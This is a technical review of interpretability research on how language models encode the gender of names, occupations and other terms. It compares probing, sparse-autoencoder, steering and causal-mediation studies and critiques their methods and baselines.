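A two-way probe has to give an answer even if the activation contains nothing about gender. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) deals with this by training probes with an extra "no information" class, using introductions in which the user revealed nothing about the attribute. The paper also appends the words "I think the gender of this user is" (or the equivalent for other attributes) before reading the activation. That probably makes the information easier to find, but it also prompts the model to work out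 the user's gender, which it might not otherwise have done.

### Why another study found much less

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, decoded the gender of names far less accurately. They took real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, rewrote each in two styles, and added an instruction such as "Sign off as Mary". The names were the ten most common for each gender in the 1990 Census. Their probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model with 28 layers, predicted the gender of the sign-off name with a peak accuracy of 0.717, at layer 5. In most later layers, accuracy was between 0.61 and 0.68.

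| Study | Names tested | Activation used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | 470, including rare and ambiguous ones | The name's own tokens, averaged over 240 sentences | 75.2% accuracy (Llama, gender direction) |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | 50 most common per gender | Last token of the message | AUC of 0.989 (Magistral) |
| Van Koevering and Field | 10 most common per gender | Average over the whole prompt | 71.7% accuracy (best layer) |

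The choice of measure explains little of the difference. If the scores for each gender followed bell curves of equal width, an accuracy of 71.7% would correspond to an AUC of about 0.79, and an AUC of 0.989 to an accuracy of about 95%. Ambiguous names can't explain it either, because the ten most common names for each gender are among the easiest to classify. Model size may contribute, though Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's smallest model had only a billion parameters.

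Averaging seems the most likely cause. In a prompt of 50 tokens, a one-token name contributes only 2% of the average, and the rest depends mostly on what the user wants written. Some later tokens may carry information about the name, but few tokens follow an instruction at the end of a prompt. Writing style affects words throughout the prompt, so averaging preserves it much better, and the same kind of probe could tell the two styles apart with an accuracy of 0.988.

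Van Koevering and Field take this contrast to mean that the model devotes less of its activation space to the name's gender than to style. They may be right, but averaging would produce a similar contrast even if the activation at the name itself encoded gender perfectly. A probe at the name or at the last token of the same prompts would help decide between the two explanations.

Their results for layer 0, the looked-up token vectors, show that a probe can score at chance level even when the information is present. All the probes scored about 0.50 there, including the style probe. Yet the two styles use different words, with more hedges such as "maybe" in one of them, so their average token vectors must differ.

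Averaging works well when the evidence for gender is spread across a text. In *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026) averaged activations over whole biographies whose gender labels came from the biographies' pronouns. Their classifiers separated the genders almost perfectly for nearly every model family.

### Features found without gender labels

Both a gender direction and a probe start from a researcher's decision to look for gender. A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations alone. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation x from a list of features z, most of which are zero for any given input:

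z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x′ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the error in the reconstruction plus a penalty on the features:

loss = |x − x′|² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

The first term favors accurate reconstructions, the second favors using few features, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. *Position* (2025) explains that an ordinary autoencoder often compresses its input into a shorter list, but a sparse one can use a list longer than the input because few entries are active at once. Each column of W₂ gives the direction of one feature. For example, the activation at "Louise" might decompose into a large amount of a feature for women's names and smaller amounts of features for French words and the start of a sentence.

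Joseph Bloom's autoencoders for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with activations of 768 numbers, are a well-known public set. The set includes 12 autoencoders with about 25,000 features each, trained on 300 million tokens of web text, according to *GPT2 Small SAEs*. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues such features, shows one from just before the model's last layer that GPT-3.5 labeled "female names". This feature is active on 0.221% of tokens, where it most strongly raises the scores of "Mae", "Marie", "Lynn" and "Louise" as the next token.

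These are all common middle names. The list of promoted tokens also includes "DeVos", the surname of the former US education secretary Betsy DeVos. The feature may therefore respond to a woman's first name and help the model predict the name that comes next, rather than mark women in general.

A second model, GPT-4o mini, labeled the same feature "names, particularly of individuals", without mentioning gender. Another feature has two labels on Neuronpedia, "male first names" and "mentions of the name 'Bruce.'" A third is labeled "people's names, particularly the name 'She'", although its other label on Neuronpedia correctly describes "She" as a pronoun. Such disagreements are a reason not to trust automatic labels without further checks. A better check is to run lists of female-coded and male-coded names through the model and measure how often the feature is active on each list.

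Features can also be narrower than gender. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes an autoencoder with 1,024 features, trained on sentences in which one person gives something to another. The sentences used 16 names, and for every name, at least one feature responded very differently depending on whether that person was giving or receiving. With so few names in the training data, a separate feature for each may have been the most efficient way to rebuild the activations. But the result shows that an autoencoder can separate individual names instead of grouping them by gender.

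Gender can also be spread over several features. Neuronpedia lists a feature from an early layer of GPT-2 small labeled "male and female gender-specific terms", separate from the feature for female names. A "female names" feature is good evidence that the model's activations group at least some female names together, but failing to find a matching feature for male names would show very little, because the same information could be spread over hundreds of features for individual names such as "Bruce".

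### Two groups or a gradient

A model could sort names into two gender groups, or it could place them along a gradient, with a name like Dakota somewhere between Luis and Alejandra. An and colleagues compared three quantities for each of their 470 names: the share of women among people with the name, the name's projection onto the gender direction, and the probability the model gave to "female" over "male" when asked about the name. All three were strongly and linearly correlated in all four models, which seems to support a gradient.

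The correlations are weaker evidence of a gradient than they look. An and colleagues replaced the actual shares with ten evenly spaced bands, so that names between 0% and 2% female went into the band for 0% to 10%, names between 2% and 5% into the next, and so on. Given the number of names in each band, a score with only two values, one for names below 50% female and another for names above, would have a correlation of about 0.92 with the bands, even though it contains no gradient.

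Ambiguous names are more informative than strongly coded ones. In static word vectors, Caliskan and colleagues found a clear gradient among 50 names that both women and men have. In current models, An and colleagues found that mentioning an occupation generally shifts the scores of ambiguous names more than those of strongly coded ones, so ambiguous names do not seem to belong firmly to either group.

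Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared their probe scores with a survey in which 398 people in the US had rated names and other items by gender. For pairs of names whose survey ratings clearly differed, the probe scores and the ratings gave the same order 81% to 88% of the time across the four models. However, the survey covered only seven names, and many of the pairs must have combined a male-coded name with a female-coded one. A model that only divided names into two groups could also order those pairs correctly.

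Averaging can also hide how a name's score varies between sentences. The model may treat Dakota as female in one sentence and male in another, depending on the preceding words. The average over 240 sentences would then fall in the middle even if no single activation did. Some kind of gradient seems likely, but the published correlations can't distinguish such a name from one that the model always places in the middle. To tell them apart, researchers would have to look at the spread of a name's scores across sentences as well as the mean.

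### One direction or several

An and colleagues' results don't establish that the models store a name's gender in a single direction, as a small example shows. Suppose every female-coded name has the activation (1, 1) and every male-coded name has (−1, −1). The direction (1, 0) separates them perfectly, but removing the part of each activation along that direction leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are just as easy to separate. The diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 also separates the names perfectly, but removing it leaves (0, 0) for both groups, so they can no longer be told apart.

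Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, found almost exactly this in real activations. They used BERT, an older Google model that processes text in both directions at once, to turn each of many short biographies into a vector. They then estimated a gender direction in several ways. For each estimate, they measured how accurately a new classifier could predict gender from that direction alone and from the rest of the vector.

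| Direction | Accuracy from the direction alone (%) | Accuracy after removing it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| From a trained classifier | 99.3 | 98.7 |
| From LEACE, an erasure method | 99.3 | 58.6 |
| Random | 60.3 | 99.1 |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time. Either estimated direction was therefore enough to read gender almost perfectly, but only one contained nearly all the gender information that a linear classifier could find. Naowarat and colleagues conclude that a concept may have no single correct subspace, and that researchers should always measure how much information about the concept remains outside the one they have found.

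The biographies contain pronouns and other clues, so the percentages don't carry over to names, but the same reasoning applies. Although Llama's gender direction classifies names about as well as the full activation, removing that direction might not make the names neutral. Gonen and Goldberg's work on debiased word vectors gives good reason to expect that it wouldn't.

The word "dimension" can mean either a direction or a single entry in the activation. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a Dutch version of BERT from scratch and used a linear classifier to separate male from female words, testing it only on words it had not seen. The classifier was right more than 92% of the time with all 768 entries and about 77% with the best single entry. Leaving that entry out made almost no difference to the full classifier. Klein and colleagues conclude that gender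 is distributed across many dimensions, which is right if "dimensions" means entries. But their classifier combines all the entries into one weighted sum, which is a single direction, so the result is compatible with An and colleagues' findings.

Klein and colleagues also found that many single entries identified male words reliably, while their success with female words varied much more. A direction with "male" at one end and "female" at the other can't represent this asymmetry, since its two ends are mirror images.

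Finally, the information might not lie along straight directions, in which case a more flexible classifier should do better than a linear one. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tried a small neural network as a probe on OLMo2-1B and found no significant improvement. Schröder and colleagues made the same comparison for gender and other identity groups across many models and datasets, and the linear classifier was usually at least as good. The neural network did better on two datasets and with some models, such as Llama-3.2-1B. Linear methods seem adequate for reading binary gender, though they may sometimes miss information.

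### What a probe needs to be compared with

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline is a set of random directions. In Naowarat and colleagues' biographies, random directions averaged 60.3% accuracy, well above the 53.5% from always guessing the same gender, because gender was so prominent in the activations that even an arbitrary direction picked up a little of it. Some random directions will do better than others. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares its results with both random directions and random labels, and measures the spread of each control around its average. The two controls differed more in spread than in average. A gender direction should therefore beat nearly all of a large set of random directions, not just the average one.

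Random labels test the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a version in which each word gets an arbitrary label and keeps it wherever it occurs. Applied to names, Mary might be an A in every sentence, John also an A and Luis a B. Nothing in the language connects these names with these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising the names. The difference between accuracy on the real task and on the control task is called selectivity, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains:

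selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

If a probe predicted gender with 95% accuracy and arbitrary labels with 90%, its selectivity would be only 5 points, and most of its success could be memorisation. A simpler probe that scored 92% and 55% would be much better evidence despite its lower accuracy, because its selectivity would be 37 points. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. Shuffled labels are also useful for other measures. When Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) shuffled the gender labels behind a score for image-reading models in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, the signal shrank by 98%.

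*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks of this kind are too unlike natural language. The best possible model for such a task looks up the labels of words it has memorised and guesses the most frequent label for the rest. This suggests a simpler safeguard for names, which is to test the probe on names that were not in its training data. Memorisation can't help there, so accuracy on arbitrary labels should fall to chance.

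An and colleagues tested on new names, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probe learned from statements of gender. Van Koevering and Field used only 20 names across 2,068 prompts, so each name occurred about 100 times. Unless they used different names for training and testing, their probe could have learned some names individually, and its score of 0.717 may even overstate how well it would do on new names.

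An untrained model is another useful baseline. Klein and colleagues' classifier was near chance at the start of BERT's training, exceeded 68% accuracy by the end of the second pass through the text, and levelled off after about 20 passes. The classifier and the words were the same throughout, so the later accuracy can't be due to the classifier alone.

None of these controls rules out a trait that correlates with gender across the whole list, such as age. To rule out such a trait, researchers have to balance the names on it, as they would in a name-swap audit.

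### Decoding and use

Even a probe with perfect accuracy and every control in place shows only that the information is available. Take name A from the background section, with the activation (2, 1) and a projection of 2.0 onto the gender direction (0.6, 0.8). Suppose that the next part of the model computes only the dot product with (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the gender direction:

(2, 1) · (0.8, −0.6) = 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0

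Adding or subtracting any amount of the gender direction leaves this result at 1.0. A researcher could read the name's gender from the activation without error, and this part of the model would still behave the same way for female-coded and male-coded names.

Van Koevering and Field's probes detected the gender of the sign-off name, but changing that gender had virtually no measurable effect on the documents, so the probes may have detected information that went unused. To show that a model uses such information, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did this by adding their gender direction during generation, which shifted a model's guess about a user's name between Luna and Max.

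## Occupations, context and training text in the gender direction

The gender direction responds to much more than names. A job title in the same sentence can change a name's projection, and mentioning a sport or a favourite food can change a probe's estimate of a user's gender. The training text contains similar associations and is their likely source. Most of the evidence for this is correlational, because researchers have usually compared finished models with outside statistics and have seldom changed the training text to measure the effect.

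### A name before and after a job title

An and colleagues ran an experiment, but they changed the prompt, not the training text. Their prompt stated a person's job, for instance that Dakota is a nurse, then asked whether Dakota is male or female, and the model completed the answer. They combined their names with 28 occupations and, as a baseline, with the word "person".

The name appears once before the job title and again after it, so only the activation at the second mention can reflect the job. An and colleagues projected the activations at both mentions onto the gender direction and measured the change. They needed the baseline, in which Dakota is just "a person", because the second mention also differs from the first in other ways, such as being part of a question. Any change in Dakota's projection in the baseline is unrelated to jobs.

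In all four models, jobs held mostly by women moved names towards the female end, and jobs held mostly by men moved them towards the male end. The probability of the answer "female" moved in the same way. Ambiguous names moved most. Strongly coded names largely kept their gender whatever the job, except in OLMo-7B.

Someone guessing from accurate statistics would also show this pattern, even though it looks like stereotyping. Women make up 90.9% of the nurses in the biographies that An and colleagues used. If there are as many women as men, and names are unrelated to jobs within each gender, learning that someone is a nurse multiplies the odds that the person is a woman by 90.9/9.1, or about 10. For Dakota, the odds rise from 29.73/70.27, or 0.42, to about 4.2, which is a probability of 81%.

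| Name | Chance of being a woman (%) | Chance if the person is a nurse (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Luis | 0.5 | 5 |
| Dakota | 29.7 | 81 |
| Bonnie | 98.8 | 99.9 |

The job has the same weight in every row, but only Dakota's probability changes much. The large shifts for ambiguous names are therefore not evidence that a model stereotypes people with those names more. Researchers could test whether a model gives the job too much weight by comparing its shifts with this kind of calculation.

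Only the job title changed, so the experiment shows that the title caused the shift in projection. But the title could have affected the answer separately, so the experiment doesn't show that the shift in projection caused the shift in the answer.

Klein and colleagues tested the reverse influence, of a gendered subject on a job title, and found it surprisingly weak. They gave their Dutch BERT 5,148 short sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber") and projected the job title onto the gender direction. The projection matched the subject's gender in 82.5% of sentences that fit the stereotype for the job, but in only 43.7% of those that did not. For women in stereotypically male jobs, it matched in 9% of sentences when the job title had no female ending and 83% when it had one.

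Klein and colleagues conclude that context often fails to override what the model has learned about a job. Their test may overstate the failure, because it records only which side of zero the projection falls on. "Plumber" could move far towards the female end after "she" and still count as male. An and colleagues measured the movement itself, so the two results are compatible. Klein and colleagues also used a very small model, trained on about 26 million words of Dutch books, and larger models may make better use of context.

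### Users who mention a job, a sport or a meal

A job title can also shift a model's representation along the gender direction, even without a name. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti wrote 25 messages for each of 50 occupations from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in which a user mentions having that job. They then applied the gender probe they had trained on statements such as "I'm a woman".

The probe's scores closely followed the share of women in each occupation. The rank correlation was 0.866 for Qwen3 14B, a Chinese model, 0.823 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 0.785 for Magistral. A rank correlation compares only the order of the occupations, so these figures don't show whether the models exaggerate the differences between occupations. A similar probe for social class matched hourly wages less well, with correlations of 0.701 for GPT-OSS, 0.430 for Magistral and 0.396 for Qwen.

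The messages often described the work as well as naming the occupation. In one, a nanny talks about preparing healthy meals and snacks for children. Part of the score may therefore come from the mentions of cooking and children, which have their own gender associations.

That possibility is realistic, because the probe also responded to things unrelated to work. The survey that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti had used to check their results for names covered 59 items in seven categories. The table gives the percentage of pairs of items that the probe and the survey ranked in the same order from male to female, counting only pairs whose survey ratings clearly differed. Random scores would match the survey's order for about half of the pairs.

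| Model | Jobs | Sports | Food | Clothes | Music | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 85.1 | 75.8 | 92.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 76.5 |
| Magistral | 97.9 | 57.6 | 84.6 | 88.6 | 83.3 | 94.1 |
| Qwen | 95.7 | 87.9 | 84.6 | 86.4 | 100.0 | 82.4 |
| OLMo | 68.1 | 84.8 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 100.0 | 82.4 |

The agreement is good overall but uneven, and Magistral's result for sports is barely better than chance. The categories are also small. Six foods allow only 15 pairs, so a perfect score for food is weaker evidence than it seems. GPT-OSS ranked the foods from beer, hamburger and steak at the male end to cheesecake, pastry and salad at the female end, which roughly matches common stereotypes. Its ranking of clothes matched them less well, with a necklace closer to the male end than a suit, and shorts closer to the female end than a dress.

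These results make it harder to measure how a model represents a name using a gender direction, because the score combines the name with everything else in the message. If a user named Connor says that he is a nurse and eats a lot of salad, a score near the middle doesn't show that the model represents the name Connor as ambiguous. An and colleagues reduced this problem by using the same sentences for every name.

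### Matching the training text

Most companies keep their training text private, but the developers of OLMo publish theirs. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti searched a random sample of 10 billion tokens from this text for mentions of the jobs and sports they had tested. For each one, they drew about a thousand passages and had OpenAI's GPT-5 label the gender of the person doing the job or playing the sport. The share of women in these passages correlated with OLMo's probe scores at 0.795 for occupations and 0.776 for sports.

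A correlation of 0.795 means that a straight line through the data accounts for about 63% of the variation in the scores. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti rightly caution that their results don't establish causation, so the correlation doesn't show that the model learned its associations from these passages.

The main difficulty is that employment, public opinion and written text all show similar gender patterns across occupations, so OLMo's scores would probably match any of them, including statistics the model never saw. The model must have learned from something in the text that plumbers tend to be men, but the share of women in passages about plumbers is only one possible source. It could also have learned this from articles about the shortage of women in the trades, or from the similarity between "plumber" and more common words such as "engineer".

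The labels are another possible problem. GPT-5 agreed well with a human annotator on 250 passages, and it could mark a passage as unclear. But where a passage had no pronoun or title, GPT-5 often relied on the person's first name, and therefore on its own associations between names and gender. If the job also influenced its labels in doubtful cases, the counts would partly reflect GPT-5's stereotypes instead of the text.

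Simple counts can also miss much of what a model learns, as van der Wal (2026), in *Taking a Step Back*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Amsterdam, found with a smaller model. Van der Wal trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, on about 90 million words of Wikipedia. For each of 54 occupations, the thesis measures how strongly the word is associated with male words such as "he" and female words such as "she" in the training text. The measure is pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance:

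PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

Subtracting the female value from the male value gives a score for each occupation. For example, suppose a job title occurs near male words 300 times and near female words 200 times, but male words are three times as common in the text as a whole. The score is then

log (300/200 × 1/3) = log 0.5 ≈ −0.69

The negative sign means a female association, even though the job title appears near male words more often.

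Across the occupations, this score had a correlation of only 0.33 with the actual share of men and women in each US job. The projections of the same words in the trained model matched the real shares better, with a correlation of about 0.5, although the model was trained only on the text. It presumably combined many weak clues, including some from related words, that a count of nearby pronouns leaves out.

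To show that a feature of the training text causes an association, researchers have to change that feature, retrain the model and compare the results. Dev and Phillips did this for static word vectors by swapping gendered words in Wikipedia, and the associations of first names survived. Van der Wal describes a related experiment in which Biderman and colleagues replaced male pronouns with female ones in the training text of Pythia, a family of open models. They tracked the models' scores on a test of stereotyped sentences, so the experiment provides little evidence about how names project onto a gender direction. Such experiments are rare because retraining a large model is expensive and requires access to the original text.

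### When gender appears during training

Saving copies of a model during training takes less computation than retraining it on altered text, and it lets researchers see the order in which the associations develop. Van der Wal's LSTM learned the gender of words such as "son" and "daughter" very early. A linear classifier applied to the model's input embeddings was about 85% accurate after one pass through the training text and about 93% accurate after three.

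The vector entry that carried the most gender information kept changing until about 30% of the way through the first pass, then stayed the same. By the fourth pass, a classifier that used only this entry was about 90% accurate. The entry mainly distinguished female words from all others, while information about male words was spread over the rest of the vector. Klein and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in their Dutch model.

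Much of this did not hold for newer designs. Van der Wal repeated the test on a version of BERT and a small Pythia model, which are both transformers, like nearly all current language models. No single entry dominated, and the classifier needed up to 10% of the entries to reach high accuracy. The concentration of gender in one entry therefore seems to depend on the architecture or on other differences between the models, such as vocabulary and amount of training text.

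The number of passes exaggerates how much slower Klein and colleagues' model was than the LSTM. Their model took about 20 passes, but each pass covered less than a third as much text.

The LSTM learned gender associations for different occupations at different times. "Nurse" acquired a female association earlier than "receptionist", though both were strongly female by the end. Van der Wal suggests this is because "nurse" occurs 783 times in the training text and "receptionist" only 66 times. Early in training, the frequency of an occupation word was the best predictor of its projection, ahead of its association with gendered words and the real gender balance of the job. Frequency became less important later.

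Van der Wal expects large models to be well past this early stage for gender, because gendered words are common in their training text. Other associations may be less developed if the words that express them are rare. Likewise, the projections of rare first names might still partly reflect how often the names occur.

### Frequency, tokens and famous bearers

An and colleagues mention three properties of a name, apart from any demographic information, that affect how models treat it: how often it occurs, how many tokens it splits into, and whether a well-known person has it. They do not analyze these effects, but each can be mistaken for an effect of gender.

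When frequency differs between the two groups of names, a probe trained on them can partly separate the groups by rarity. Frequency can also distort the gender direction, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment with "boy" and "girl".

The number of tokens in a word matters because An and colleagues compute the word's vector by averaging its tokens' activations. Suppose a model splits "Alexandra" into "Alex" and "andra". The activation at the first token depends on "Alex" but not on "andra". If the projections are 0.2 at "Alex" and 2.0 at "andra", the average is 1.1, and Alexandra looks much more ambiguous than a one-token name with a projection of 2.0. Using only the last token would avoid this particular distortion.

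A name can carry associations with a famous person who has it. A model may associate the name Serena with tennis as well as with women, and the gender direction responds to sports. The name's projection could therefore differ from that of an equally female-coded name without a famous bearer. Adding an ordinary surname could help check for this, because it makes the famous person a less likely referent.

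These artefacts probably don't explain the main results for common names, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained their probe on statements of gender, not on names. The risk is greater for rare names. A rare name may score near the middle because the model associates it with both genders, or because the model has learned little about it.

### Genders outside the axis

A gender direction places everyone on a line between female and male. Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, cite a survey of 176 papers on gender bias in language technology, over 93% of which also treated gender as binary. They also criticise Bolukbasi and colleagues for regarding the analogy between "prostate cancer" for "he" and "ovarian cancer" for "she" as appropriate and preserving it in their debiased vectors, which assumes that nobody with ovaries is called "he".

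Hafner and colleagues tested how closely 16 models tie gender to sex by measuring the probabilities of words in the models' output, not activations. Each prompt described a person by one of ten sex characteristics, as in "The person who has testosterone is", and the possible endings were "a man", "a woman" and five terms such as "transgender", "nonbinary" and "genderfluid". No model ever gave one of the five terms the highest probability. Hafner notes in *Do language models have an issue with gender?* that tying gender to sex characteristics overlooks cases such as women with polycystic ovary syndrome, who may have elevated testosterone.

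The study also combines the results into a score for how strongly a model prefers the conventional ending to the others. The score rose from 0.42 for the smallest model to 3.22 for Mixtral, the second largest, and had a rank correlation of 0.89 with model size. It is hard to interpret, because "a man" is far more common than "genderfluid" in almost any context. A cleaner comparison changes only the characteristic, for example from testosterone to estrogen, and measures how the probability of the same ending changes. In that comparison, "a man" was still generally more probable after male characteristics and "a woman" after female ones, and the pattern for "a man" became more consistent in larger models. The other terms showed no consistent pattern.

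Some models gave terms such as "genderqueer" a lower probability than most of a set of random nouns, which included "windscreen" and "courthouse". Hafner and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have no meaningful representation of these terms. But a model can have a meaningful representation of a word it rarely produces, and another of their experiments suggests that this is the case here. They put the gender terms into the prompt, as in "The person who is genderqueer has", and compared the probabilities of 110 illnesses with those for the same prompt about "a man". In Mixtral, "genderqueer" raised the probability of somatic symptom disorder and dissociative identity disorder the most. The model must have some representation of the word's meaning for it to change the predictions so specifically.

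Across the models, terms for transgender and gender-diverse people tended to raise the probability of mental illnesses relative to physical ones. The phrase "a woman" had the same effect in GPT-2 and RoBERTa but not in the largest T5, Llama and Mistral models. The difference between mental and physical illnesses was not statistically significant for every term in those three, so the evidence is weaker for newer models than the overall pattern suggests. A medical chatbot with the same association might attribute a transgender patient's physical symptoms to a mental illness.

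Hafner writes that attempts to fix gender bias in modern models remain superficial. The study can't show this because it covers only pre-trained models, which haven't had the later training that developers use to make chatbots less offensive.

The findings above don't locate gender-neutral or nonbinary language inside a model. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) looked for it in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The study searched for neurons, the individual units of the small networks inside each layer, that were more active on feminine, masculine or gender-neutral sentences than on the other two kinds. The neutral sentences used words such as "they" and "firefighter". In the larger of the study's two datasets, most of the selected neurons were in the first three layers.

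You and colleagues tested the neurons by switching off those for two of the three forms and asking each model to rewrite sentences in the third. The share of feminine words in feminine rewrites rose by 0.17 percentage points in Qwen, or about one extra word in every 30 sentences of 20 words, and by 0.89 points in Llama. Human judges saw a clearer benefit, finding the intended gender in 85% to 87% of ordinary rewrites and in 94% to 99% of those made with neurons switched off.

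The neutral neurons were the least reliable. When You and colleagues left only these active in Llama, the share of neutral words in neutral rewrites fell by 0.31 points. One likely reason is that "they", "person" and "firefighter" have little in common except that they don't specify a gender, so a model may not need neurons that respond to all of them. The early position of the other neurons also suggests that many of them detect particular words, such as "she" or "waitress". Neutral wording is different from nonbinary identity, since people also write "they" about someone whose gender they don't know.

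A single axis can't represent these distinctions. Suppose a model keeps separate counts of the evidence that a person is female and the evidence that the person is male, and the gender direction measures the difference:

| Input | Female evidence | Male evidence | Position on the axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user named Mary | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A user named Dakota | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A user who gives no clues | 0 | 0 | 0 |
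| A user who says "I'm nonbinary" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last three users have the same score for different reasons. A probe with an extra "no information" class, like the one in *Reading Between the Prompts*, could separate Dakota from the user who gives no clues. Recognizing the nonbinary user would require another class with its own labeled examples.

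## Switching components off: name recognition and stereotyping

A probe shows only that gender information is available, so researchers change something inside a model to find out whether the model uses it. These experiments can also test whether a model relies on the same parts to recognise Mary as a woman's name and to assume that a nurse is a woman. If it does, removing the assumption will also damage the model's knowledge of names. Veloso and Schütze conclude that factual and stereotypical gender are severely entangled, but *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) concludes that the mechanisms are independent.

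### Patching, ablation, steering and circuits

Patching copies an activation from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another. For example, a researcher runs a model on "The man said that" and records the value of one neuron at the word "man". They then run the model on "The nurse said that" and replace the same neuron's value at "nurse" with the recorded one. If "he" becomes more likely, the neuron can carry gender information that affects the pronoun.

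Ablation replaces a component's value with zero or with its average over many inputs. If a neuron's value normally stays between 4 and 6, setting it to zero gives later layers an input outside the range they were trained on, and the output may get worse for reasons unrelated to gender. Using the average, 5, is usually less disruptive, but it can still create a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

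Steering adds a direction v to the activation h while the model generates text:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the activation the other way.

Patching and steering show that a component can change the output, while ablation tests whether the component is necessary. A component may matter even if ablating it has no effect, because two neurons can carry the same information and either may be enough to produce the output.

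A circuit is a set of components and connections that can perform a task largely by itself. To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance remains.

### A nurse, a man and a pronoun

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues were among the first to run such experiments on gender, in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). They adapted causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for tracing how a cause produces its effect. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their recovery. The method separates the part of the drug's effect on recovery that passes through the aspirin from the rest. In a language model, changing a word in the prompt corresponds to giving the drug, and a neuron corresponds to the aspirin.

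In their worked example, the model continued "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the relative change in the ratio:

total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 93

To find a neuron's indirect effect, the researchers leave "nurse" in the prompt and set only that neuron to its value for "man". If this raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.21, the indirect effect would be 0.21/0.14 − 1 = 0.5. To find the direct effect, they put "man" in the prompt but keep the neuron at its value for "nurse".

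Vig and colleagues applied this to 2,873 prompts about 169 professions. The average total effect was about 112 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in an untrained copy, so the model must have learned the association in training. Patching a tiny fraction of the neurons matched the effect of patching all of them. Most of the neurons with the strongest effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer.

They also patched attention heads, the attention mechanisms that work side by side in each layer. They used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model could continue with "was caring" (if "she" is the nurse) or "was screaming" (if "she" is the farmer). Patching 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them, and the first six they selected were in layers 4 and 5.

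The neuron experiments can't separate stereotypical from factual gender. "Man" is male by definition, so a neuron with a large indirect effect may be passing on that fact when the model predicts the pronoun, and may not have contributed to the model's original preference for "she" after "nurse". Vig and colleagues describe their results as locating gender bias, but it would be safer to say that the neuron experiments locate gender.

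### Steering a guess about a name

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used their gender direction to steer models between the names Luna and Max, asking for the user's name 100 times at each steering strength. The answers shifted in proportion to the strength. Steering with their race and class directions changed the models' guesses about where a user's parents came from and which neighbourhood the user lived in.

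The experiment shows that the gender direction can influence the model's output. But it tests how gender affects a name, while the usual concern about bias is that a name affects something else. A closer test would give the model a real name, remove the projection of the name's activations onto the gender direction, and check whether a later recommendation changed. Strong steering can also push activations beyond anything a real name would produce.

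*Micro-experiment*, a forum post, describes an informal test of Google's Gemma-2-2B using one pair of prompts, "John was a young" and "Mary was a young". The model's most likely completions were "man" and "woman". Steering weakly against a group of female features changed "woman" to "man", but steering five or ten times as strongly against the male features never produced a female word. By the post's rough measure, gender features accounted for 73.8% of the activation behind "woman" and 28.8% of that behind "man". The post suggests that male is the model's default and that female words need active female features.

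One pair of prompts is far too little to establish this, and steering can have strange effects. In the same test, strengthening the male features made the model describe John as a young, energetic cat. Still, the idea fits an older result from van der Wal's LSTM, where the entry with the most gender information mainly separated female words from all others.

### Twenty kinds of prompt

GKnow covers the distinction that Vig and colleagues' neuron experiments did not cover. Each prompt has a subject that suggests a gender and an expected answer that depends on that gender. For example, the answer to "Mary is nice, isn't" is "she". Veloso and Schütze use five kinds of subject and five kinds of answer. The table gives a female example of each combination they used. Dashes mark the combinations they left out because the subject and answer would be of the same kind.

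| Subject | Pronoun | Gender | Name | Factual word | Stereotypical word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | – | female | Mary | mother | nurse |
| The woman | she | – | Mary | sister | nurse |
| Mary | she | female | – | mother | nurse |
| The sister | she | female | Mary | – | nurse |
| The nurse | she | female | Mary | mother | – |

The eight combinations that involve "nurse" depend on a stereotype, and the other twelve count as factual. The stereotypical words include 40 occupations and 62 adjectives such as "nurturing" and "assertive". There are only 20 names, including Mary, Lisa, John and David. All are common and strongly gender-coded, so the results don't extend to names like Dakota.

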